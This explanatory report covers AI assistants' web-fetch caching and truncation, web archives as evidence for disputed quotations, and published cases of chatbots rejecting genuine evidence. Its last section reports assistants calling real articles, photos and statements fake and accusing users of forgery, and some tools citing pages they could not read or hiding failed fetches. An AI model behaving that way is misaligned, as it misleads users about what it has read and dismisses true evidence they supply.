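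Government pages may go for months without changing and then change all at once. Jones and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which .gov and .edu pages changed less often than commercial ones over four months. Bowers and colleagues note in CJR that whitehouse.gov keeps its address but changes its content and structure with each new administration. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts the turnover on German university sites at about 27 percent of addresses a year, counting pages that appear or disappear but not edits to pages that remain.

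None of these studies covers software documentation or company policies. Documentation often has a release number, and terms of service often have an effective date. Either can show that a user and an assistant read different versions, but a date alone doesn't show which sentences changed.

### From a changed page to a changed sentence

If 27 percent of news articles change and an update alters or removes 21 percent of sentences, roughly 6 percent of all news sentences no longer appear in their original form. With the lower counts from Spangher and May, the estimate is closer to 3 percent. The worked example in the previous section assumed 5 percent.

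That figure still needs adjusting to estimate the probability that an editor changed the worker's sentence. Many articles are updated more than once, which raises the probability. Many edits change only a word or a comma, which matters for an exact quotation but often not for the dispute. The probability also depends on the publisher, and the Guardian changed about half of its articles. People also don't choose sentences to quote at random. If they favour new developments and striking remarks, they will pick the kinds of sentence that editors are more likely to change.

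These studies also don't measure the main rival explanation, that the worker misquoted. The medical review by Baethge and Jergas covers errors of content, not wording. The rate of misquotation probably depends on how the user got the words. Someone who copies and pastes will rarely get the month wrong, but someone who read the article a week ago easily could. The worked example put misquotation at 6 percent, slightly above the figure for a changed page, so a small error in either figure could reverse their order.

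## How old and incomplete an assistant's copy can be

The longer an assistant keeps using a copy from before an edit, the more likely the edit is to lead to a dispute. Newspapers often update breaking news within hours, so a tool that reuses a stored copy of a new article for a day will often supply text that the newspaper has already replaced.

Chen and colleagues, mostly at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, measured how long these copies last and what they leave out. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they questioned OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, xAI's grok-4.3 and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 through developer interfaces. They also tested two Gemini models, less fully, and the free consumer apps of ten services.

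### Tracing an answer to a version

The researchers ran two websites with the same content. One used Cloudflare, a delivery network, with caching turned off, and the other sent its pages directly. If both sites gave similar results, the delivery network wouldn't be the cause.

A program computed the unguessable codes on each test page from a secret key, the page's identifier, the code's position and the version number. If a code appeared in an answer, the researchers knew which version of the page it came from and how far down the page it was.

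To test for reuse, they followed the same steps each time:

1. Ask a question that makes the service fetch the page.
2. Wait, and meanwhile edit the page, repair an error on it or leave it alone.
3. Ask for a different code, which the first answer did not contain.
4. Check the website's log for a new request.

If the service gave the correct code without requesting the page again, it had kept a copy of the page, since its earlier answer would not have been enough. If it gave the old version's code after the page was edited, its answer was outdated.

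The researchers couldn't plant codes or read the logs on other people's websites, so they chose eight public addresses that return a number that only rises, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain. They recorded each number every five minutes and asked each service for it every 45 minutes for about three days. If a service gave the number recorded two hours earlier, its answer was two hours old.

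### How long an edit stays out of the answers

The delay depended on the vendor, as the table shows. Asking about a page repeatedly did not change how soon OpenAI or xAI downloaded it again. The researchers did not test this for Anthropic because its tool had kept every web page for more than three days.

| Service | When answers showed an edit to a test page | Typical lag on public counters |
|---|---|---|
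| OpenAI | from about 30 minutes | about 1 hour |
| xAI | after a day or more | about 8 hours |
| Anthropic | after a day or more | about 11 hours |
| Google | fetched the page again each time, in a small check | close to zero |

Suppose somebody asks Claude about the article at 11:50, and the newspaper changes March to June at noon. The worker reads the new version at three o'clock and quotes June. Claude's tool may still supply the 11:50 copy, which says March, and could do so the next morning. If nobody had asked about the article before the edit, the tool would probably have fetched the June version. Claude is therefore more likely to receive an old copy of an article that many people are asking about, although Chen and colleagues could not measure how often this happens.

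OpenAI's copies are more complicated than the table shows. After its tool had fetched the new version of a page, about 60 percent of the follow-up answers still gave the old one. These outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens and took less time, as if the model had not read a new page. For both outdated and current answers, the website received one request, about three seconds after the question. The researchers suggest that the tool answers from the copy it already has and uses the fetch to refresh that copy for the next question. This is a guess, since they cannot see inside the tool, but it also fits the counters. With questions 45 minutes apart, an answer based on the previous question's fetch would be about 45 minutes old, which is close to the one-hour lag.

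If they are right, an assistant can answer the first question after an edit from the old text and the next question from the new text. The worker might see March in one reply and June in the next, even though nobody changed the article in between. An editor could also misread the newspaper's server log, since a visit from OpenAI's fetcher after the correction doesn't show that the user received the corrected text.

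Some copies were much older than typical. The US standards institute NIST has a counter that changes every minute, but in most rounds Anthropic's tool answered from a copy it had retrieved on 24 October, more than ten days earlier.

Anthropic's results were similar for homepages. The researchers picked 90 homepages that change often and asked each service to quote the words after a fixed line on the page. Anthropic's tool reports when it retrieved its copy. Of its answers, 65 percent came from copies more than an hour old, and 7 percent from copies more than a week old. The researchers had also asked about every page 20 minutes earlier, so the tool had retrieved these copies before that first question.

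For the other services, the researchers had to infer staleness by comparing two answers. They asked about each page twice, once using its normal address and once with a random tag added to the address to force a new fetch. If only the tagged answer matched the live page, they counted the normal answer as stale. Because models also misquote pages, they used the cases where only the normal answer matched as a measure of ordinary error. Anthropic had 20 stale answers against 3 errors. The differences for OpenAI (10 against 9), Google (17 against 13) and xAI (12 against 4) were not statistically significant. Without a retrieval time, even researchers who were saving their own copies of the page could not reliably tell an old answer from a wrong one, and the worker has much less information than they did.

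### The instructions that publishers send

A newspaper can limit how caches store and reuse an article through the Cache-Control header, which its server sends with the page. With "max-age=60", a cache may reuse the page for a minute. "No-store" forbids keeping a copy, "private" forbids it for caches that serve more than one person, and "no-cache" allows a copy but requires the cache to check with the site before each reuse.

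Chen and colleagues served the same page under 19 cache settings and asked the assistants about it again after intervals of 2.5 to 80 minutes. OpenAI's tool reused its copy for about half an hour, whatever the setting. xAI's tool never refetched a page during the test. Anthropic's tool also reused pages regardless of setting until 15 October. From 17 October it refetched pages marked no-store for every question, but still reused those marked private or no-cache.

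The change only partly carried over to public homepages. When a page limited how long a copy could be reused, 76 percent of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the limit. When a page was marked no-store, meaning that no copy should be kept, 42 percent of answers complied, and the rest came from copies at least a day old. A newspaper that corrects the closing date therefore can't reliably make assistants stop using the old one.

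HTTP also lets a cache check its stored copy of a page and download the page again only if it has changed. A server can label each version of a page with an ETag (a short identifier) and a Last-Modified date. When a cache wants to reuse its copy, it sends these back, and the server replies with either "not modified" or the new text. The developer tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never made this check and downloaded the whole page each time they returned to it. Among the consumer apps, only Mistral's made the check, and only once.

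If these tools kept the ETag, assistants could also use it much like a version number. Different ETags on two copies of the plant article would suggest that the page had changed between them, though a server can issue a new ETag after a trivial change.

### Errors that a tool remembers

Services store errors as well as pages. Chen and colleagues made a new page return an error, asked the services about it, repaired the page and asked again. The errors they used were 503 (site temporarily unavailable), 404 (page missing) and 403 (request refused).

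Anthropic's tool did not return to the repaired page during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI's tool sent no request for about 25 minutes, then fetched the repaired page, but 70 percent of the answers after that still quoted the original error. xAI's tool detected repairs to 503 and 403 errors promptly, but not to 404 errors.

Anthropic's tool also usually sent only one request when a server returned an error, whereas OpenAI's tried three to eight times. If the newspaper's site fails for a few seconds when Claude requests the plant article, Claude may be unable to read it for the rest of the day, even though the worker has it open in a browser.

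An answer that hides a failed fetch is more dangerous than one that reports the error, because it misleads the user about what the assistant has read. When Google's fetch failed on some counters, Gemini often gave a number more than a day old. On an earthquake feed, where every fetch failed, it gave times that had never appeared in the feed. These matched the time of the question except for the year, which was two to four years too early.

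An assistant can link to a source it couldn't read. On the public homepages, xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, yet in 46 percent of its answers it said it could not read the page. OpenAI also cited pages it said it couldn't read. If an assistant tells the worker that the article gives June and links to it, the link shows which address the assistant was asked about, but not that its tool obtained the text.

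### Text that never reaches the model

Even a copy from the right minute can lack the disputed sentence. To find out why the developer tools miss text that JavaScript supplies, Chen and colleagues put the codes in five places:

- in ordinary page text
- scrambled inside a script on the page
- scrambled in a separate script file
- in a readable block of data that a script copies onto the page
- in JSON-LD, a block of structured data that search engines read and browsers don't display

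All three services returned the codes from the ordinary text and none from the other four places. A script must run to unscramble a code, and none of the services seems to run scripts. They also never requested the separate file. But the last two kinds of page contained the codes in plain characters, which can be read without running anything. The services probably delete everything inside script tags when they convert a page to text.

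About 40 percent of the popular homepages the researchers checked contained JSON-LD. A news site can use it to record when an article was published and last modified, so this step may remove the date that would have explained the dispute.

xAI's tool also has a length limit. It read only the first half megabyte of a page, although it downloaded the whole page, and it didn't tell the user. OpenAI and Anthropic returned every code from pages of up to two megabytes. The median homepage in the study was 158 kilobytes, so most news articles should fit. A long live blog might not. If it puts new entries at the top, the tool would drop the oldest ones, which are the entries that early readers are most likely to have quoted.

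A developer who wants to save money can limit how much of a page Claude receives. One two-megabyte page used about 760,000 input tokens, which is a good reason to set the optional length limit. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by a developer who writes as rhyannonjoy, describes a tutorial fetched with a limit of 5,000 tokens. The text broke off in the middle of a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial began, so a search of that copy for any sentence in the tutorial would have failed. On another page, where the code examples needed JavaScript, Claude received little more than a title and a placeholder, and correctly explained why the examples were missing.

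OpenAI's tool rejects some file types after downloading them. It read web pages, plain text, JSON and PDF files, but not Markdown, XML, CSV or Word documents. This depended on the server's label for the file. When Chen and colleagues sent identical text under different labels, the tool read the text labelled as plain text and rejected the text labelled as Markdown. OpenAI's answers reported an unsupported file type, so these rejections are less likely to cause a false denial than xAI's silent cut.

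Google's URL context tool for Gemini also does not support paywalled content, according to Google Cloud. If the worker subscribes to the newspaper, they can read paragraphs that the tool cannot obtain.

### Asking for a fresh copy

In versions of Anthropic's tool from March 2026 onward, developers can turn off the cache with a setting called "use_cache", which is on by default. Anthropic advises switching it off only when a user explicitly asks for fresh content or the source changes quickly, because a new fetch takes longer. A disputed quotation seems a good reason to accept the delay. However, the developer chooses the setting when setting up the tool for a request, so an application would have to detect the dispute and send a new request with the cache off. Classmethod's writer looked for the same option in Claude's consumer app and did not find it.

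A developer could also use the setting to check whether the article has changed, by fetching it first with the cache on and then with it off. If the stored copy gives March and the new one gives June, the assistant has two dated versions and good evidence that the page changed. The old copy, usually a nuisance, would then support the worker.

The other vendors document less control:

- OpenAI's live-access setting only permits the tool to contact websites. It does not stop the tool from answering out of a stored copy, as the 30-minute delays show. The documentation from OpenAI describes no way to bypass the cache, and its citations give a page's address and title without a retrieval time.
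- Google's tool reports the address and whether retrieval succeeded. The documentation offers no setting that forces a live fetch and warns that indexed content may be stale.
- The web search settings that xAI lists cover domains and images, with none for freshness.
- If Amazon's cache has no copy of a page, according to AWS, the model may either tell the user or answer from the best information it has.

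Google's good results may not apply to the plant article. Google's tool checks Google's index before fetching a page live. The researchers' pages were new, so the tool had to fetch them live, but it would probably find a stored copy of a newspaper article.

ChatGPT's offline mode uses only indexed and cached pages. In its help article *Offline web search in ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that results may not include the time when a page was indexed or cached. It recommends an official source for anyone who needs to confirm what a page said at a particular time. Elsewhere in its help pages, OpenAI describes the mode as a poor fit for "audit-grade evidence".

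Users without access to any of these settings may still be able to force a new fetch by adding an extra item, such as "?x=1", to the end of the address. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all treated the altered address as a different page and fetched it again. Common tracking labels did not work with Anthropic's tool, which ignores them. Claude cannot try this by itself, because the tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but it could ask the worker to paste the altered address. Many sites ignore an unfamiliar item and return the usual article, though a few may return something else.

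### How far the measurements apply

Chen and colleagues observed the requests arriving at their websites and the answers coming back, but not what happened in between, so they can show that an answer was old but often not why. Most conditions had only a few runs, and the API budget was about $400.

The study used one model from each of the three main vendors, and all three have since released newer ones. The results may still apply to the newer models, because the fetch tool, not the model, stores pages, and different models from the same vendor shared stored pages in every completed trial. A bigger concern is that both websites were new and obscure, and a vendor may refresh a well-known newspaper more often. The counters and homepages suggest that long delays also occur on established sites, but they don't show how common such delays are for news articles.

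Consumer apps can also differ from the developer tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app reused a page for a different customer in all three runs. Gemini reused it only for the same customer, Grok was inconsistent, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched it again each time. Vendors can change these rules without notice, as Anthropic did midway through the study. The figures are from autumn 2026, so developers who rely on them should repeat the tests.

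Even so, an assistant that tells the worker "the page does not say that" is often describing a stored extract. The page may have changed since the tool saved it, the tool may have discarded part of it, and the worker can't see when it was retrieved. Fetching the page again can correct an assistant that has the older text. But if the worker read the article before the newspaper removed a sentence, a newer copy will still lack the words they quoted.

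## What archives and version records can prove

If the newspaper has replaced March with June and the assistant's tool can get only the June text, an older copy could still support the worker. Web archives hold many such copies. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run since 1996 by the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* puts the archive's holdings at more than a trillion pages.

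### Looking up a snapshot

Most public archives support Memento, an extension to HTTP defined in RFC 7089 (2013) that lets a program request a page as it was at a chosen time. The program sends the page's address, with the date in an Accept-Datetime header, and the archive directs it to a snapshot. The Memento-Datetime header in the reply gives the time the archive captured the page. A program can also request a TimeMap, which lists every snapshot the archive has of one address. Aggregators merge the lists of several archives.

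For a disputed quotation, the full list of snapshots is more useful than the nearest one, because the assistant needs copies from both sides of a possible edit. The nearest snapshot can also be far from the requested date. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021), in *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, asked a Canadian government archive for a US health agency's homepage as of 8 February 2006. The archive, which had recently moved to a new address, sent them to a snapshot from 26 October of that year, with different content. The assistant should therefore use the snapshot date given in the archive's reply.

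Programs can search the Internet Archive's index of captures. Each entry gives the capture time, the server's status code and a digest, which is a hash of the stored data. If two captures have the same digest, the assistant needs to read only one of them. Different digests don't prove that the text changed. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, by Aturban, Klein and colleagues, points out that two archiving tools can save the same text with different compression and so produce different digests.

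Suppose the newspaper published the plant article on 2 November and edited it on 9 November. The assistant could check the worker's quotation in four steps:

1. Search the index for the article's address. It lists captures from 3, 6 and 12 November, all with status code 200. Those from 3 and 6 November have the same digest.
2. Fetch the captures from 6 and 12 November. Adding "id_" after the timestamp in a Wayback Machine address returns the page without the archive's banner and rewritten links.
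3. Extract the text of both, standardise the spacing and quotation marks, and compare them sentence by sentence.
4. Search the older text for the worker's sentence.

The comparison shows one difference, "March" in the older text and "June" in the newer one. The assistant can now tell the worker that the article did contain the sentence on 3 and 6 November and that the newspaper changed it between 6 and 12 November, but the assistant still doesn't know when the plant will close.

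### The gaps between captures

A snapshot that contains the disputed words is strong evidence that the page once included them, because an archive is unlikely to contain a sentence that was never on the page. Their absence from a snapshot is weaker evidence that they never appeared, since each snapshot shows the page at only one moment. If the Wayback Machine had captured the article only on 12 November, its copy would not show what the article said in the first week. Even identical captures from 3 and 12 November would not rule out a change in between, because publishers sometimes restore an earlier text.

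The worker's colleague, who quotes the article as giving April, is harder to answer. None of the three captures contains "April", but the newspaper could have printed it for an hour on the first afternoon. If an archive captures a page at random moments, λ times a day on average, the chance that it misses a version that stayed up for *d* days is:

Pr(no capture) = e^(−λ*d*)

An archive that captures a page at random times, once every four days on average, would miss 17 percent of versions that lasted a week and 98 percent of those that lasted two hours. In the earlier worked example, the odds that the page had changed, rather than been misquoted, were 5 to 6. Finding no snapshot of the missing version lowers those odds to about 1 to 7 if it would have lasted a week, but barely changes them if it would have lasted two hours. Real captures aren't random, since archives visit popular pages more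 often, but brief versions are still the easiest to miss.

The capture time can also mislead because it applies only to the page's main file. The archive may have saved the images, scripts and other files minutes or even years earlier or later, and the snapshot shows the closest copy it has of each. Suppose the closing date appears in a fact box loaded from a separate file, which the archive first saved after the edit. The snapshot from 3 November would then show June. The assistant can avoid this mistake by checking the capture time of the file that contains the disputed words.

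Opening a snapshot can change it. Aturban, Klein and colleagues opened one with a missing image. Their request prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live web, and the next day the snapshot included it.

### Publishers that number their versions

Wikipedia gives every saved edit a revision number, and a link with that number opens the article as it stood after the edit. Unlike a web archive, the history has no gaps between versions, so a sentence that appears in none of the revisions was almost certainly never in the article. The exceptions are text in revisions that administrators have hidden and text from templates, the reusable blocks that many articles use for boxes and tables. An old revision displays the current form of its templates, so a figure in a box may be newer than the text beside it.

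The preprint server arXiv numbers each version of a paper and keeps the earlier ones available. A paper's address without a version number opens the latest version. If a user quotes version 1 and the assistant reads version 3, the assistant can settle the matter by opening version 1.

Most journals offer less. Many display a Crossmark button from Crossref, a registry of identifiers for scholarly works. The button shows whether the publisher has reported a correction, retraction or other update. It doesn't store the earlier text, and it relies on publishers to report changes, so it would probably miss the stealth corrections described earlier.

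Perma.cc, a service from Harvard Law School's library, lets authors and courts save a page when they cite it and link to the saved copy. A copy made on the day the plant article appeared would support the worker's quotation. But someone has to save the page before it is edited, and a worker reading the news probably wouldn't think to do that.

### Whether a snapshot stays the same

Archives alter pages to display them. Jones and Shankar (2016), in *Rules of Acquisition for Mementos and Their Content*, found this while comparing the text of almost 700,000 archived pages from more than 20 archives. The Wayback Machine adds a banner, as does the UK National Archives, which also puts the words "ARCHIVED CONTENT" at the start of the text. Archive.is removes the spaces and line breaks from a page's code, so the whole document becomes a single line. A direct comparison of the same page from two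 archives would therefore show differences even if both had captured identical text.

Jones and Shankar removed each archive's additions, extracted the text and standardised the spacing before comparing anything. One text-extraction library often returned nothing, and some archives reported the wrong character encoding, which garbled the text. An assistant that doesn't notice an empty extraction could report that a snapshot lacks the worker's sentence when it has read no text.

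Aturban and colleagues tested whether archives return the same page each time. They chose 16,627 snapshots from 17 archives and opened each one 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019. After each visit, a program computed one hash from the page's files, including images and style sheets. The researchers left out banners and used the unaltered stored text where an archive supplied it, so they expected each snapshot to produce the same hash every time. Only 11.55 percent did, and 16 percent produced a new hash on every visit.

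The causes were mostly innocent:

- A script on one page picked one of three header images at random.
- Archives added files that had been missing, or substituted a copy from another date.
- Cloudflare, which one archive used to deliver its pages, scrambled email addresses to deter spam.
- Some archives upgraded their software or had temporary faults.

These results mean that a changed hash is poor evidence of tampering, because a different header image was enough to change the hash. For the same reason, they don't show how often the words of an article changed. Hashing only the extracted text makes more sense for a dispute over a quotation, but even that hash can change if the archive redirects the request. In one case, a request for a page captured in August 2008 later led to a capture from November 2009 with different content.

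One dispute was about whether snapshots had been altered. In December 2017 Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host, apologised for blog posts from about a decade earlier. The following April, Reid and her lawyers said that someone had compromised the blog, its archived copies or both, and that the content was fabricated. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues argue that an independent record would have strengthened the archive's case.

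Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019), in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, designed a record for checking whether an archived snapshot has changed. Their program computes hashes of the snapshot soon after its capture, writes them to a small file and stores copies of the file in several archives. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and compare. To hide a change, an attacker would have to alter the snapshot and every copy of the file. The record can't show what happened before it was created, and no such scheme has come into wide use.

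Snapshots can also get lost. During the same 14 months, four archives moved to new addresses without giving programs a way to find the new ones. Aturban and colleagues had sampled 1,981 snapshots from those archives. After the moves, 537 were missing or had a different capture time, status code or original address. The researchers never found 20 of them again, including 18 from Perma.cc.

### Altered snapshots at archive.today

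In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found the operator of archive.today tampering with snapshots. The site, which also uses the address archive.is, saves pages on request and is popular for getting around paywalls. Its operator is anonymous and has no connection with the Internet Archive. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* traces the affair to the blogger Jani Patokallio, who had written about who might run the site. In January, code on archive.today's CAPTCHA page began using visitors' browsers to flood Patokallio's blog with requests.

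Mitchsavl describes the response in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article for the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. Editors opened a discussion on 7 February about whether to keep linking to the site. Many objected that some sources survived nowhere else. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had edited archived pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with Patokallio's name. Two days later, the discussion closed with a decision to deprecate the archive and remove about 695,000 links to it from some 400,000 pages.

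One editor disagreed in the comments on the article, pointing out that the evidence concerned a single feud and asking how anyone could infer that the operator altered snapshots in general. Mitchsavl replied that the operator already had a history of malicious practices. A few days earlier, answering a different editor, Mitchsavl had asked how anyone could trust such an operator not to alter large parts of the archive with an automated tool. In the case of the plant article, the operator had a motive to change pages about Patokallio but has no obvious motive to change a closing date, so an archive.today snapshot containing "March" would still favour the worker. Given the doubts about the operator, though, it would be unwise to rely on that snapshot alone for a legal claim, and a matching copy from an unrelated archive would make the evidence much stronger.

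Checking a second archive won't catch every deception, because website owners can recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page from the one readers get. Several archives might then accurately save the same misleading text.

### Publishers that block the Internet Archive

Many newspapers now try to stop the Wayback Machine from archiving their sites. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, checked news sites' robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may visit. In January, 241 sites disallowed at least one crawler that the reporters had linked to the Internet Archive. By May they had found 382, 342 of them local outlets. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper publisher, owned about 80 percent of the sites on the January list.

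The publishers restrict the Archive's access mainly because of concerns about AI companies using their articles. A New York Times spokesperson said that AI companies violate copyright by using the paper's archived articles to compete with the newspaper. The Guardian, which limited the Archive's access without blocking it completely, worries that AI companies could collect articles through the Archive's programming interfaces.

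Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, called these concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) and described how the Archive limits and monitors automated access. The digital rights group EFF argues that blocking archivists destroys the historical record over a dispute they did not start. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. But "unfounded" is too strong, because the Washington Post found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets in 2023, according to The Next Web.

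Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine doesn't use three of the crawler names that outsiders associate with it. A count of 23 major publications in The Next Web is based on one of these, "ia_archiverbot", and Fortune (2026) also gives the figure of 23. The reporters kept another of the three names in their own count because publishers block it believing that it belongs to the Archive. Some of the 382 sites may therefore not be stopping the Wayback Machine at all. USA Today Co.'s papers, however, also disallow "archive.org_bot", which is not among the names Graham ruled out.

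Some blocks also hide snapshots that already exist. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, a search for the Des Moines Register's address returns a message that the Wayback Machine has excluded it. The conflict was still going on in late June 2026, when the Internet Archive updated a help page where it defends its work and says it is talking to publishers.

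The worker's article reports a plant closure, which is typical local news and the kind most likely to be missing from archives. If the newspaper blocks archives, the lack of a snapshot is no evidence of whether the quotation is genuine. The assistant should distinguish between an address with no captures, an address excluded from the archive and a lookup that failed. Automating these checks also raises a legal question for vendors, because the Internet Archive's terms allow use of its collections only for scholarship or research.

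### Dead links and invented links

A user may also bring a quotation with a link that no longer opens. The page could have disappeared, or an AI model could have made up the address. An archived snapshot of that address shows that the page once existed, and can show whether it contained the quotation. Anyone auditing AI-written references can use the same test on a large scale.

The test works much less well when there is no snapshot. According to the Internet Archive, its data scientist Sawood Alam found that the Wayback Machine had saved only about 15 percent of the vanished pages in Pew's study of disappearing web content. If a dead link is equally likely to be real or invented, and invented addresses never have snapshots, then finding no snapshot raises the probability that the link was invented from 50 to only 54 percent when the archive holds 15 percent of the real pages. If the archive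 holds 80 percent, the probability rises to 83 percent. Coverage may be higher for the pages that people and AI models tend to cite, but it will be lower for publishers that block archives.

An entry in an archive doesn't always prove that a page existed, because archives also save error messages. The National Library of Ireland's former web archive returned a success status code for a saved Amazon page that was really a "service unavailable" message. A program that counted such entries as proof would accept some invented links, so it has to read the saved text as well as the status code.

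### What a version record should contain

An assistant that records its own fetches depends less on what archives happened to save. The manifests that Aturban and colleagues designed are a useful model. They include the original address, the snapshot's address and capture time, selected server headers, the hashes, and the exact commands that produced them. An assistant's record needs a few more fields because its fetch tool may reuse an earlier copy of a page or shorten it.

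| Field | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Address requested and address reached | Which page the tool read, including any redirect | Whether the site sent other visitors the same text |
| Time of the original download | The latest moment at which the text could have been written | When the publisher last changed it |
| Route (live, cached or archived) | Whether the text may be older than the request | How the page looked at other times |
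| Snapshot address and capture time, if archived | Where other people can check the same copy | What the page contained between captures |
| Status code, size and any cuts | Whether the download failed or the tool discarded text | Text that a script would have added |
| Publisher's version number or ETag | Which version the publisher's server supplied | Whether two versions differ in the disputed sentence |
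| Hash of the extracted text, with the method used | Whether a later copy matches exactly | What changed, if it doesn't match |
| The text itself | Whether the retrieved copy contains the quotation | Whether the claim is true |

The recorded download time has to be when the tool fetched the page from the site. If the tool fetches a page on 3 November, reuses that copy on 12 November and records only the later date, it will look as if the newspaper still gave March after the edit.

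A hash takes up little space, but without the text it can't show which month the article gave. It can only confirm a copy, so the worker would have to supply the whole text, processed in the same way. Keeping the text along with the hash solves that problem. However, a vendor that holds both could change both, so an outsider has little reason to trust the match unless someone independent received the hash before the dispute began.

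## Reported cases of assistants denying what users showed them

A dated snapshot helps the worker only if the assistant accepts it as evidence. Since 2023, users and journalists have published conversations in which assistants rejected genuine articles, photographs and screenshots, often calling them fake. Most of these disputes concern recent events or deleted posts rather than edited pages, but they are much like the plant dispute because the user has seen something that the assistant's own information doesn't contain.

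### Arguments about the year

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 through early access and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, Gemini called them all fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and cited tiny details in Google's image search results as signs of forgery. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes Karpathy's account.

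Gemini's training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy suspected that this early version also had an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. He had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once it was on, Gemini looked up the date, accepted it and apologised.

More articles may have failed to help because they all came from the same person. Suppose a model puts the probability that the year is 2025 at 1 in 10,000, and a convincing article from 2025 is 100 times as likely to turn up if it really is 2025. One article raises the probability to about 1 percent, and three independent articles raise it to 99 percent. But if the model suspects that one person forged all three, the second and third add almost nothing. A web search or a web archive's copy avoids this problem because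 the evidence doesn't come from the user, as the worker's own screenshot does.

The Wikipedia entries were real, so the specific flaws Gemini listed in them were not evidence of forgery. An assistant could list equally specific flaws in a genuine screenshot of the plant article.

Assistants sometimes doubt the date even when they have been given the correct one or can search the web. The same review quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI and asked Gemini 3 to edit it. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in an imagined future, and GPT-5 as an invented model. Its reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and no sign of this reasoning. Another user reported that Gemini often doubted the date during coding work and sometimes doubted the results of its own web searches. Blair guesses that Google trained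 the model on so many evaluations that it became too quick to treat any situation as a test.

Other Gemini models have had similar trouble. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that the model said the year on a security camera picture was wrong. Another found that the consumer site gave the correct date while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post by a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes how Gemini added references to a website in 2026 and every link led to an error page. The model explained that it took 2026 to be in the future. The consumer site gave the same user several good, current links.

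In the best-known early case, the assistant had the right date, so the case doesn't fit this pattern. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes a conversation from February 2023, days after Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot. A user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film would come out on 16 December 2022, that today was 12 February 2023, and that the release was therefore still in the future.

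Bing said that the year was 2022. When the user checked a phone calendar, Bing suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or had the wrong settings. According to Fast Company Middle East, it cited the web, the news and the calendar as proof, and told the user to admit the mistake and apologise. However, The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reports that Bing gave the correct date when users asked for it directly. A search would not obviously have helped, since the correct date was already in the conversation. Nothing the user said resolved the argument. Microsoft told Pringle that it expected mistakes during the preview, and it later restricted how people could use the bot.

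### Breaking news

In September 2025, after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, a user on X showed Perplexity's bot a White House statement about the death. The bot called it "a fabricated White House graphic and quote", according to Primetimer. Perplexity said its X bot lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere, and removed the bot from the site. CBS News also found a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, said Kirk was alive.

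On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several assistants a question that assumed the capture had happened, without giving them any document. ChatGPT answered "That didn’t happen" and attributed the supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity said that claims of a capture probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's assistant got the news right.

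Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry whom Barrett had consulted, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later and no longer got the error. On 5 January, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism repeated Wired's question to ChatGPT, which this time searched the web and answered correctly.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior". The training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024, so the model had no record of anything later. The Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), arguing that if the training cutoff were the limit, ChatGPT's answers would be outdated every time. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time.

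Searches cost money and slow down replies, so an automated system decides which questions need one. That system can wrongly classify a question as answerable from training data. The worker's question about redundancy pay could look like a general question about employment law, and the assistant might then answer without looking at the article.

The retest is weaker evidence than it seems. There was much more coverage of the capture by 5 January, and Marcus believes OpenAI had patched this particular problem within hours. He infers the patch only from the improved answer, but if there was one, the retest doesn't show how ChatGPT normally decides when to search. The other assistants are better evidence for the Tow Center's view, because Google's models and Claude also have training cutoffs but handled the news correctly on the same day.

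Perplexity's failure may have had a different cause. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources. The answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which suggests that Perplexity had fairly recent material and may have been relying on outdated stored pages. If so, a search that returned the same pages would not have corrected the answer.

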